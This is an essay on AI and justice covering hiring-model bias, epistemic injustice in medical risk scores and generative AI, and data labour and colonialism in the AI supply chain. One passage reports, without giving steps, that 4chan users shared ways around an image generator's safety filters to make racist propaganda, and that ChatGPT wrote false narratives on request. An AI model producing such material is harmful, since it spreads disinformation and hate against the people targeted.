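Language models do not always reproduce the racial prejudices in their data when choosing between job applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave fourteen models pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black people and the other a name typical of White people. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Each of the thirteen later models either showed no significant difference or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or gender. An earlier audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), found that names helped applicants with some models and hurt them with others.

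*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Some had undergone alignment training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences. When candidates were otherwise identical, these models selected women 13 per cent more often than men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than those without a disability. In past experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer. The models had only small preferences before alignment training magnified them. In the one family of models whose training data Wang and colleagues could inspect, the alignment data included much less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or Black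 people.

These results count against a simple version of the loop, in which old prejudice passes directly from records into decisions. Developers can weaken or even reverse a bias, at least one they have thought about. But experiments like these hold qualifications constant and vary only the information about identity that the model receives, so they can't detect a disadvantage that comes from the qualifications themselves. A model could treat Emily and Lakisha alike when their applications match and still reject Lakisha because she went to a worse school, or Lisa because she spent two years at home.

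### Rejected everywhere

Wang and colleagues add that a minority of employers account for most human discrimination in hiring, whereas the preferences they found appeared in models from every company they tested. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if the next employer uses the same model.

If ten employers each reject half of the same applicants independently, only about one applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same model and cut-off, half will be. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first large-scale evidence that hiring algorithms in actual use, all from the vendor pymetrics, reject some people for every position they apply for. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4 per cent for all ten, even when the employers used different pymetrics models. The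 overall pattern of rejections also differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce. This is stronger evidence than the 4 per cent figure alone, because ten independent employers that each rejected about 72 per cent of applicants would produce much the same figure.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Whether such repeated rejection is unjust depends partly on who would have got the jobs otherwise, a question the paper goes on to consider. If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, 40 will go without, however many models the employers use. Using several models gives someone like Behm another chance when one misjudges him, though if he is hired, another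 candidate goes without. A single accurate model might also choose better than a mixture of bad ones. For structural injustice, the greater danger is that the same kinds of people are among the 40 every time, and that their growing career gaps help keep them there.

An American lawsuit may show how often many employers reject the same applicant. The plaintiff says that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the suit's age discrimination claim. Workday told the court in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions" in dispute (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but Workday says that each customer chooses and configures its own screening features, and that two different companies built those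 features using different data. If that is right, thousands of employers could share a vendor without sharing a model, and the plaintiff's rejections might have many separate causes.

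## Whose knowledge counts: epistemic injustice and AI

Lisa could explain the gap in her career, but a hiring model that subtracts points for gaps gives her no chance to. She may lose the job, and she also goes unheard on a subject she knows better than anyone. Philosophers call this second kind of wrong epistemic injustice, after the Greek word for knowledge. Miranda Fricker introduced the term in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) for a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, build on her account but acknowledge that Black feminist writers had explored similar ideas before her.

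### Fricker's two kinds

On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person who is speaking. Doubting a speaker isn't always unjust, since some people are unreliable. Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. He tells the truth and the evidence supports him, but the all-white jury can't bring itself to take his word over hers. The jurors wrong him both by convicting him and by treating his word as worth so little.

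Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice comes from a gap in shared concepts that keeps a disadvantaged group from understanding or conveying its own experience. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to describe what had happened and gave "personal reasons", so the office turned her down. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, explain that she came to understand her experience only after talking to Lin Farley, who ran a women's programme at the university. Farley and her students had been comparing similar experiences in a seminar, and these discussions led them to coin the term "sexual harassment".

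The professor also lacked the concept, but that did him no harm. Nobody had deliberately kept it from Wood, so Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, with no perpetrator.

### Unfairness without a prejudiced listener

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice is for listeners to notice their prejudices and correct for them. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, agrees that individual virtue matters but thinks institutions also need to be just. The way an institution gathers and assesses testimony can shut people out without anyone deciding to.

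In their chapter of Browne and McKeown, the philosophers Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin call unfairness between individual speakers and listeners "transactional", and unfairness in the background conditions "structural". In one of their examples, from Anderson, it usually makes sense to give more weight to speakers with better credentials, but some groups have much less chance of getting those credentials.

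The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which Kay and colleagues describe, could have involved both kinds of unfairness. Officials repeatedly dismissed residents who complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, until academic investigators found high levels of lead. Prejudice may explain this, but even an unprejudiced official might have trusted a chemist over the residents. If few people in Flint had the chance to become chemists, the town would have struggled to be heard even without prejudice.

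Jaggar and Tobin's account closely follows Young's definition of structural injustice. On their account, institutions that produce and share knowledge put some groups under systematic threat of domination or exclusion, while others freely develop their abilities as knowers. This suggests a different remedy from Fricker's. The official in Flint may have no prejudice to correct, so the town needs better schools, or an inquiry that has to investigate complaints whoever makes them. Fricker similarly argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice too, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest wrongful treatment.

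### The patient and the score

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and software now uses such data to predict which patients will misuse opioids. The dominant product is Bamboo Health's NarxCare. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) discusses Kathryn, a patient whose story first appeared in *Wired*. She had severe pain from endometriosis, and in July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell because her risk score was high. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She later worked out that the software was probably counting strong medicines for her sick pets, but she couldn't get her record corrected.

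Drawing on research by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, Pozzi lists factors that raise a patient's score, including how far she travels for her medicine, how many doctors she sees, any criminal record and any history of sexual abuse. A patient may have to travel far because she lives in a rural area, or see several doctors because her illness is complicated. The company does not disclose how much each factor counts.

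An X-ray can confirm a broken bone, but with chronic pain a doctor often has only the patient's word. The doctor then looks for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. Being a gentleman was one in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become another, and doctors have a strong reason to defer to it, since those who prescribe opioids to high-scoring patients can lose their licences. Bamboo Health says its scores are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making".

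Pozzi calls this injustice structural because individual doctors can do little about it. An unprejudiced colleague can overrule a doctor who doesn't believe women about pain, but the colleague and the pharmacist will see the same score as the doctor. Some patients may also stop telling their doctors about a history of abuse if it counts against them. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists this kind of silence as "testimonial smothering", in which speakers hold back because they expect a hostile reception.

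In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi argues that the software also causes hermeneutical injustice. Medicine already has a definition of addiction, but in practice a high score replaces it, and neither doctor nor patient can challenge the new meaning. Pozzi calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Some doctors don't tell patients about the monitoring, and one told interviewers that he kept it "secret as much as possible". This secrecy makes it very hard for a patient to understand why she can't get her medicine. This second charge is less convincing in Kathryn's case. She understood her illness and eventually her score too, and her main trouble was that nobody with the power to help would act on what she knew.

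Whether a doctor should believe the patient or the score depends partly on how good the score is. Suppose that 50 of a clinic's 1,000 pain patients misuse opioids, and all 1,000 deny it. A score that flags 40 of these 50, along with 95 of the other 950, classifies nearly nine in ten patients correctly. But 95 of the 135 flagged patients are telling the truth, so a doctor who disbelieves everyone with a flag will be wrong about 70 per cent of them. If a better score flagged 45 of the 50 and only 10 of the others, 82 per cent of the flagged patients would be misusing opioids, and the doctor would have good reason to doubt them.

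The evidence on real scores is discouraging. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, is sceptical of many claims about epistemic injustice in medical AI but accepts this one. He cites a 2021 study of one of NarxCare's component scores, which found that wrongly flagged patients were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Such patients particularly need treatment. A different opioid score, from the health software company Epic, also predicted poorly in its first external evaluation, according to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

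### Adverts that nobody can compare

Kathryn at least knew that a doctor had refused her, but many people never find out that software has treated them differently from others. Milano and Prunkl discuss algorithmic profiling, in which software infers facts about people from their data and uses those facts to choose which posts, adverts or search results each person sees. They cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers set the gender on Google's advertising settings page to "female" and received fewer adverts for high-paying jobs.

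A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs has no obvious reason to be suspicious, because each advert looks ordinary. To notice the pattern, she would have to compare her adverts with a man's. People who watch recommended videos at home, unlike people in a seminar room, don't know what the others are seeing and hearing. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation", and they think it takes away the chance to compare experiences that Farley's seminar gave Carmita Wood.

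They divide making sense of an experience into three stages, formation, uptake and application. People first have to form a concept, as Farley's group did. Then society has to take it up, and individuals have to recognise that it applies to them. Fragmentation can interfere with each stage. People who can't compare experiences may never notice a new pattern that needs a name. Social media companies moderate posts by fixed categories that users have little chance to revise. And an applicant who knows what sex discrimination is may accept an employer's explanation that she lacked some qualification, when a comparison with other applicants would have shown otherwise.

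The last of these cases stretches Fricker's idea. Wood knew what the professor had done but had no concept for it, whereas the applicant has the concept but doesn't know what the employer did, which looks more like an ordinary lack of evidence. Milano and Prunkl could reply that the result is much the same, since neither woman can recognise the wrong or complain about it. Their claim that victims seldom discover such patterns alone also has good support. Researchers with a large set of records, not patients, found the bias in the hospital software that predicted cost.

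Despite personalisation, the internet makes it far easier for people in the same position to find each other, as Milano and Prunkl accept. A support group for rejected applicants could serve some of the same purpose as Farley's seminar, though its members would first have to suspect that they had something in common.

### Four kinds in generative AI

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's account to generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or video. They distinguish four kinds of epistemic injustice, two testimonial and two hermeneutical.

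*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model repeats prejudice from its training data and people believe the model over those it discredits. In January 2023, the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write text based on 100 false narratives, and it complied for 80 of them. With GPT-4 two months later, it complied for all 100. Some of the text repeated the lie that the parents of children killed in the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. NewsGuard's test showed what the model would write on request, but it did not measure how often the model misled ordinary users.

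That makes the example hard to separate from *manipulative testimonial injustice*, in which people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the message board 4chan, for instance, shared instructions for getting around the safety filters of Microsoft's image generator to make racist propaganda. Kay and colleagues also include cases where people dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, as when a candidate for the US Congress falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake.

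*Generative hermeneutical ignorance* is a model's failure to represent an experience because it lacks the cultural background to interpret it. For example, a blogger noticed that the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors of past centuries the same broad American grin in imaginary group selfies. It even showed Aztecs smiling beside Spanish conquistadors.

*Hermeneutical access injustice* occurs when people get worse information because of who they are or what language they use. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 about the same airstrikes in different languages. The average death toll it gave for a strike on alleged Kurdish fighters was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and the tolls it gave for Israeli strikes were lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. People on opposite sides of a war could therefore ask about the same strike and get different death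 tolls.

All these examples involve models from 2023 or earlier, and the hiring experiments with Black-sounding and White-sounding names show how much a model's behaviour can change in a few years. The shortage of material in many languages may be harder to fix. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports that Bengali has thousands of times fewer language resources than English, though the two have similar numbers of native speakers. It also finds that mBERT, an older multilingual model, ignored or distorted Bengali dialects. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that this mismatch between how widely people use a language and how much of it exists in digital form is itself a source of hermeneutical injustice.

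### Can a machine disbelieve someone?

Unlike Tom Robinson's jurors, who had beliefs about Black men, a formula that adds points for distance travelled presumably has no beliefs about anyone. Whitaker (2024), in *Technological bias, illusory impartiality, and the injustice of hermeneutical obstruction*, observes that people tend to mistake this lack of beliefs for impartiality.

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, says outright that AI systems commit testimonial injustice, and gives the example of recruitment algorithms that rank minority candidates below equally qualified rivals. This seems to stretch the term too far. The candidates may well have suffered discrimination, but ranking them didn't involve doubting anything they said. Similarly, NarxCare calculated Kathryn's score without asking her, and the people who disbelieved her were doctors and pharmacists.

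But Hummel points out that the doctors may not have been prejudiced. Clinicians often trust software too much (automation bias), and a doctor who would defer to a score about any patient is not prejudiced against a particular group. Such deference may be bad medicine but not testimonial injustice as Fricker originally defined it.

Anderson's structural version handles the case better because it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. The rules that push doctors to consult the score, the threat to their licences and the lack of any way to correct an error together keep Kathryn's knowledge out of the decision. The drawback, familiar from the dispute over wrongs without culprits, is that it is harder to say whom Kathryn should resent than to see why Tom Robinson should resent the jury.

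A chatbot that interviews patients would be closer to Fricker's listener. If it recorded men's reports of chest pain as urgent and women's identical reports as anxiety, it would do what a prejudiced doctor does, whether or not it believed anything. The patient would have the same grievance whether we called this testimonial injustice in an extended sense or blamed the hospital for using the chatbot to decide whom to take seriously.

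### Errors that affect everyone

Suppose a speech-recognition system gets one word in ten wrong, whoever is speaking. Everybody has a reason to be annoyed, but nobody seems to be the victim of an injustice. Fricker's account supports this verdict. Clanchy (2023) explains in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* that, for Fricker, someone's failure to make themselves understood is a hermeneutical injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group they belong to.

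Clanchy objects that this requirement doesn't fit one of Fricker's own examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A successful science writer can't get his partner or the police to understand that another man is stalking him, though he doesn't belong to a marginalised group. If his case counts as an injustice, belonging to such a group can't be necessary. One could instead call him unlucky and reserve "injustice" for patterns that follow social position. This would fit Young's definition better, since it refers to large groups.

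An algorithm can also harm some people more than others when its error rates are equal across groups. Suppose a score meant to predict opioid misuse wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest patients in every group. A flagged patient with a broken bone can point to an X-ray, but one with chronic pain has only their word, which the score has undermined. A rich patient can perhaps pay for a second specialist, while a poor one goes without treatment. The usual comparison of error rates between groups would miss this injustice because it doesn't measure patients' power to get errors corrected.

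### Help with finding the words

Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers, an example Pozzi takes from Fricker. Today a woman could describe her symptoms to a chatbot at any hour and learn that she may have a common, treatable illness. That would surely reduce a hermeneutical disadvantage. In Milano and Prunkl's terms, it would help her with application. A chatbot might also reach women who are too embarrassed to ask a doctor.

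A chatbot is less help when the concept doesn't exist yet. One with no records later than 1974 could not have supplied the term "sexual harassment". It might have linked Wood's trouble to other women's and even suggested a name, but a name that only she had heard would not have helped her much when she claimed benefits. Other people had to adopt it, which is why Farley's seminar mattered. If thousands of women each discussed the same problem privately with a chatbot, they might feel better informed but never discover how many others shared it.

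An available concept can also be the wrong one. Pozzi mentions Edmund White's novel *A Boy's Own Story*, whose narrator can't recognise himself in what American society of the 1950s said about homosexuality. A model trained mainly on such descriptions might have repeated them to him in a confident tone. Hummel sees more promise in using accurate AI to gather data on rare or stigmatised diseases, which may lack good concepts, and to lend credibility to patients whom doctors would otherwise doubt. He adds that if patients need evidence from AI before doctors believe them, that could itself be a symptom of injustice.

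### Is "inaccurate" enough?

A sceptic could say that describing people as knowers adds little. Kathryn's score was inaccurate, and if such scores are wrong more often about poor or sick people, they are also biased. Engineers should fix both problems, and we can explain why without introducing a new kind of injustice.

Hummel raises a version of this worry, arguing that people who allege epistemic injustice often presume it without showing that anyone received less credibility than they deserved. If a score were much more accurate than patients' own accounts, doctors who relied on it might be responding properly to the evidence. Even if some injustice remained, the benefit to patients might outweigh it. His demand for evidence is useful, since it would be odd to treat every blood test that contradicts a patient as an injustice.

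In *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) answer the broader sceptical view by arguing that epistemic harms are distinct from more familiar harms, though the two often occur together. Their example, which Kay and colleagues retell, is a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole because of his COMPAS score and stayed in prison even after he had shown his supervisors evidence of the mistake. The word "inaccurate" describes the score but not the failure to act on his evidence. An ordinary clerical error could have led to the same wrong. A more accurate program would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't give the remaining victims a hearing.

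Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, give a different argument against judging AI depictions by their accuracy. When a model describes a social group, there may be no settled fact to match, because members disagree about who they are and who may speak for them. Accurate depictions can also do harm. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, an image generator that draws nurses in that proportion is accurate, but it may still strengthen the expectation that caring is women's work. Engelmann and Susser would judge a depiction by whether it lets people take part in society as equals, a standard they take from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. Their argument challenges both Fricker's followers and the sceptics, because it treats the problem as one of status more than knowledge.

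Hummel's own distinction shows the limits of accuracy as a standard in Kathryn's case. Before anyone can test an opioid score, somebody has to decide what it should predict and what doctors should try to achieve. A program might reduce prescriptions very effectively and still leave people in pain. Patients know things about living with pain that bear on this choice. If nobody consults them, they can't object on grounds of inaccuracy, because there is not yet a prediction to check.

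## Data labour, minerals and the charge of colonialism

AI companies pay many people to draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, rate chatbots' answers and decide whether a video is too violent to post. These are examples of data labour, the human work of producing, labelling, rating and moderating the material that AI systems depend on. Data labour comes late in a supply chain that begins with mining.

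### From the mine to the moderator

Many of the small capacitors that steady the power supply in electronic equipment contain tantalum. Much of the world's tantalum comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring Rwanda, where people often dig the ore by hand, without a contract, for a few dollars a day. Armed groups have fought over some of the Congolese mines. Traders and smelters mix ore from many places, so a company that buys a component may not know which mine the metal came from. Most of the chips that train AI models, by contrast, are designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC in highly automated factories with skilled staff.

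Companies next collect data by copying text and pictures from the web and recording what people do with their products. Workers in Nairobi who reviewed footage from the built-in camera in Meta's smart glasses reported that some of it showed people having sex. According to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*, their accounts prompted a British data protection inquiry, a Kenyan privacy investigation and an American class action.

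Sama, an outsourcing company, employed these workers. After Meta ended its contract with Sama, the company announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta told the BBC that Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama said Meta had never notified it of any failure, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta ended the contract because workers had spoken out.

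During the layoffs, WageIndicator, an organisation that studies pay around the world, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports preliminary results from 57 anonymous volunteers. Their average age was about 27, and most had a degree. In the month before the survey, the women earned an average of 21,850 Kenyan shillings (about $170) from their main platform or outsourcing company, and the men earned 26,107 (about $200).

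After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. Only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, which allows for costs that self-employed workers pay themselves, such as electricity, internet access and insurance.

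The women earned less per month, but not necessarily less per hour. More of them passed the hourly minimum, so the men may have worked longer, and some reported 229 paid hours in the month. The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, described a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. A worker would have to finish almost one task a second at that rate to earn $200 in 200 hours.

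Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, though WageIndicator thinks the layoffs may have raised that figure. The survey covered only 57 volunteers, so it can't show what data workers typically earn in Kenya, let alone in other countries.

Content moderators, who remove violent and sexual posts, have taken their complaints to court. In May 2022, Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. In January 2023, Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation hub that Sama ran. More than 180 moderators then sued over their dismissal, seeking $1.6 billion in compensation. They alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Some had earned $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in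 Kenyan court*. Sama and Meta defend their employment practices.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was not based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. A judge rejected this in 2023 and held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software, according to Nothias's overview of the Kenyan suits. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed. Meta wanted the Supreme Court to consider the question too, but a judge refused to pause the moderators' case in the meantime, Mwananchi reported.

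The labour court then postponed the rulings it had planned for 12 February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In April, Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) carried a one-sentence report that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, but it gave no details of any order. In November, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

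### Subcontractors and their clients

A content moderator's employer, the employer's client and the court that would hear the moderator's complaint may all be in different countries. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io mapped how data work flows out of 39 African countries. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of their findings, the work goes first to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

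Suppose a labelling contractor spends $60 of every $100 it charges on wages. If it raises wages by half, it has to charge $130 to make the same profit, and clients can go to a rival that still charges $100. A kinder manager would face the same problem but could probably pay more if every contractor had to. The low pay therefore seems to have a structural cause.

The workers have few ways out. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience. So many other people have entered the field that work is hard to find. The state could help, but Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government is so eager for outsourcing jobs that it has effectively taken Meta's side. That article is mainly about a different lawsuit, but a government that competes for contracts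 has an obvious reason not to drive clients away.

### Avoidable or deliberate?

*Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, a master's thesis by Sharma (2025), applies McKeown's types to this chain. Sharma classifies the harms of mining as avoidable, because years of reporting have made them foreseeable, and the exploitation of data workers as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain the arrangements they profit from. Sharma places moral responsibility with the multinational companies at the end of the chain, where power is most concentrated.

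It is easy to show that companies could foresee the harms linked to minerals, since an American law of 2010 made listed companies report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. It is harder to say what they could do about those harms. Some buyers responded to the law by avoiding the region altogether, which cost miners income. A technology company probably gains little from the miners' poverty, since the ore is a tiny part of the price of a server, and it could pay for better tracing and safer mines. The miners' low pay and unsafe conditions therefore seem avoidable, but the war in eastern Congo may be beyond any company's power to stop.

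Chip-making may not be unjust to its own workers. It matters here mainly because the few companies that dominate it could demand better records from their suppliers. If the workers' accounts are right, the smart-glasses footage looks more like one company's fault than a structural injustice, because that company decided what to record and who would watch it.

In data labelling, the client clearly benefits from low prices and could afford to pay more. An extra $200 a month for each of the 1,108 people Sama laid off would have cost about $2.7 million a year. That would roughly double the earnings in WageIndicator's survey, and the expense would be negligible for Meta, so the injustice is avoidable. Sharma's stronger label requires evidence that clients work to keep pay low, and buying at the market price isn't enough to show that.

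The moderators' case comes closer. If Meta did tell Majorel not to hire people who had worked for Sama, it used its position to punish or exclude them, and other moderators would have had good reason to keep quiet. Meta's long fight over jurisdiction is weaker evidence, since companies often contest lawsuits to avoid paying. Nothias reports that the moderators' main demand is for mental health support like the support Facebook offers staff elsewhere. That Meta already pays for this support in other countries is good evidence that it knows the work can harm people and is able to help. But Meta saves money by not providing care and gains nothing from the trauma itself, so Bufacchi's question about whether a company intends the side effects of its plans applies here too.

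### Data colonialism

Much of this chain runs from poorer countries to rich companies, and some writers call it colonial. The best-known version of the charge is data colonialism, which the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). Their argument is mostly about users rather than miners or labellers. They argue that companies appropriate human life itself by arranging everyday activities to produce data, then treating the data as a resource that is there for the taking. On their account, everyone who relies on connected devices in daily life loses out, in London as well as in Nairobi. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, adds that people in the global South are especially at risk because their digital protections are weaker.

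Couldry and Mejias accept that this is capitalism, but they also call it colonialism because an employer at least buys labour for a wage, whereas colonisers seized land and minerals without any real bargain. Those seizures helped make industrial capitalism possible, and they think the seizure of data is preparing another stage of capitalism. Mollema lists the four components of historical colonialism that they rely on: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations that secure it, an unequal division of the proceeds, and an ideology that justifies the arrangement. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to people before taking their land. It was read in Spanish, which those people couldn't understand.

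The comparison has an obvious weakness, because offering free email doesn't involve conquest. Colonial rule killed millions of people and deprived others of their governments. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism lacks this violence, and say that it continues colonialism's function of taking resources rather than its methods. That makes the thesis coherent, but for the people who lived under colonialism, the violence was a large part of what made it wrong.

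Data also differ from land because a company can copy them without taking away the original. A farmer who loses a field can't plant it, but a couple whose evening was recorded on smart glasses still had the evening. Defenders of the comparison can reply that the couple lost control over who would watch the recording, and that companies can use data to rank or influence the people who produced them. These losses are serious, but they seem closer to a loss of privacy or power than to the loss of a field, and one can object to them without calling them colonialism.

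Critics also worry that the word "colonialism" blurs historical crimes. If a well-paid Londoner with a smartphone and a Congolese miner are both colonised, the term no longer identifies what is distinctive about the miner's position. Couldry and Mejias can answer that the harms are unequal and build on older inequalities. A better answer may be to apply the word to other parts of the AI supply chain. Mollema uses "AI colonialism" for domination and oppression in how companies develop and use AI, including the extraction of natural resources. In Congo, this extraction continues a colonial practice, since the Belgian company Union Minière mined copper and cobalt there under colonial rule.

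Writers on decolonial AI are concerned with ideas as well as minerals. Mollema discusses the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte, who builds on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's theory of the "coloniality of power", the idea that colonial hierarchies of labour, race and knowledge outlived the empires. Ricaurte argues that one-way flows of data from South to North concentrate wealth and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign technology and knowledge. Rachel Adams, a South African scholar, warns that reformers can adopt the language of decolonisation while dropping its more radical demands. Mollema, drawing on the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, proposes abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI development creates or reinforces. This proposal is rather abstract, and it is hard to tell from it whether a data labeller in Nairobi most needs higher pay,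 a union or a job at a Kenyan AI company.

In *The supply chain capitalism of AI*, Valdivia (2025) calls much the same chain "supply chain capitalism", a term the anthropologist Anna Tsing coined in 2009 for an economy in which large companies work through networks of subcontractors. Valdivia applies it to mining, electronics, digital services and electronic waste, with a focus on data centres in Mexico, and urges people who study algorithmic harm to investigate the whole production line.

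Tsing's term doesn't depend on a comparison with conquest, and it fits the layoffs in Nairobi well, because Meta could end more than a thousand jobs without dismissing anyone itself. It is less helpful for explaining why the mines and labelling offices are in Africa while the head offices are in California. Colonialism is a large part of the history that explains this. The word "colonialism" therefore seems justified for some of the chain's origins, but not for everything that happens when someone uses an app.

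### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Data work may still be better than the local alternatives. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended its pay by saying that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most people in WageIndicator's survey earned at least the minimum wage. Even the Oversight Lab, a fierce critic of Meta, called the 2026 layoffs devastating, which suggests that the jobs had value to the people who lost them.

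Philosophers often answer that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is the best-known treatment of such cases. Suppose a labeller could earn $150 a month elsewhere, a client would pay up to $1,000 for the work, and the labeller accepts $200. The labeller gains $50 and the client gains $800, so the client gets 94 per cent of the benefit, largely because the labeller can't afford to refuse.

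A fair share is harder to define. Wertheimer's own standard was roughly the price in a competitive market, and when thousands of people compete for a few jobs, that price may well be $200. If it is, the client hasn't exploited anyone by this standard. A structural theorist would say that the standard doesn't account for why $150 is the best alternative. If unjust institutions have left people with such poor options, a price that reflects those options can pass the injustice on, even in a perfectly competitive market.

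Another philosopher, Matt Zwolinski, raises a different problem about sweatshops. If a company does nothing wrong by hiring nobody in a poor country, it seems odd to condemn it for offering jobs that people there want. But being free to stay out of a relationship doesn't make someone free to enter it on any terms. A doctor may turn away a new patient, but may not accept the patient and then treat them carelessly. Similarly, a company that hires moderators takes on duties to them that it didn't owe them as strangers.

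The moderators' work may not have benefited them at all. Motaung's suit alleges that misleading job adverts gave no warning of what the work involved. Someone who takes a job on those terms and leaves with lasting psychological harm could easily be worse off than if they had never applied.

Janah's argument also applies only to very high wages. These might draw nurses and teachers into labelling, but that doesn't justify leaving waiting time unpaid or denying moderators counselling. The more serious worry is that if conditions improved in Kenya, companies would move the work to a cheaper country. A common international standard could reduce that risk, at least among the countries that adopted it.

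### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first binding treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries, and most of its protections also apply to self-employed people.

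Pay is the main exception. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but only to "give consideration" to extending it to others. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts this as a significant loss, because platforms could still pay freelancers piece rates below the minimum. The platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks might not have to raise its pay.

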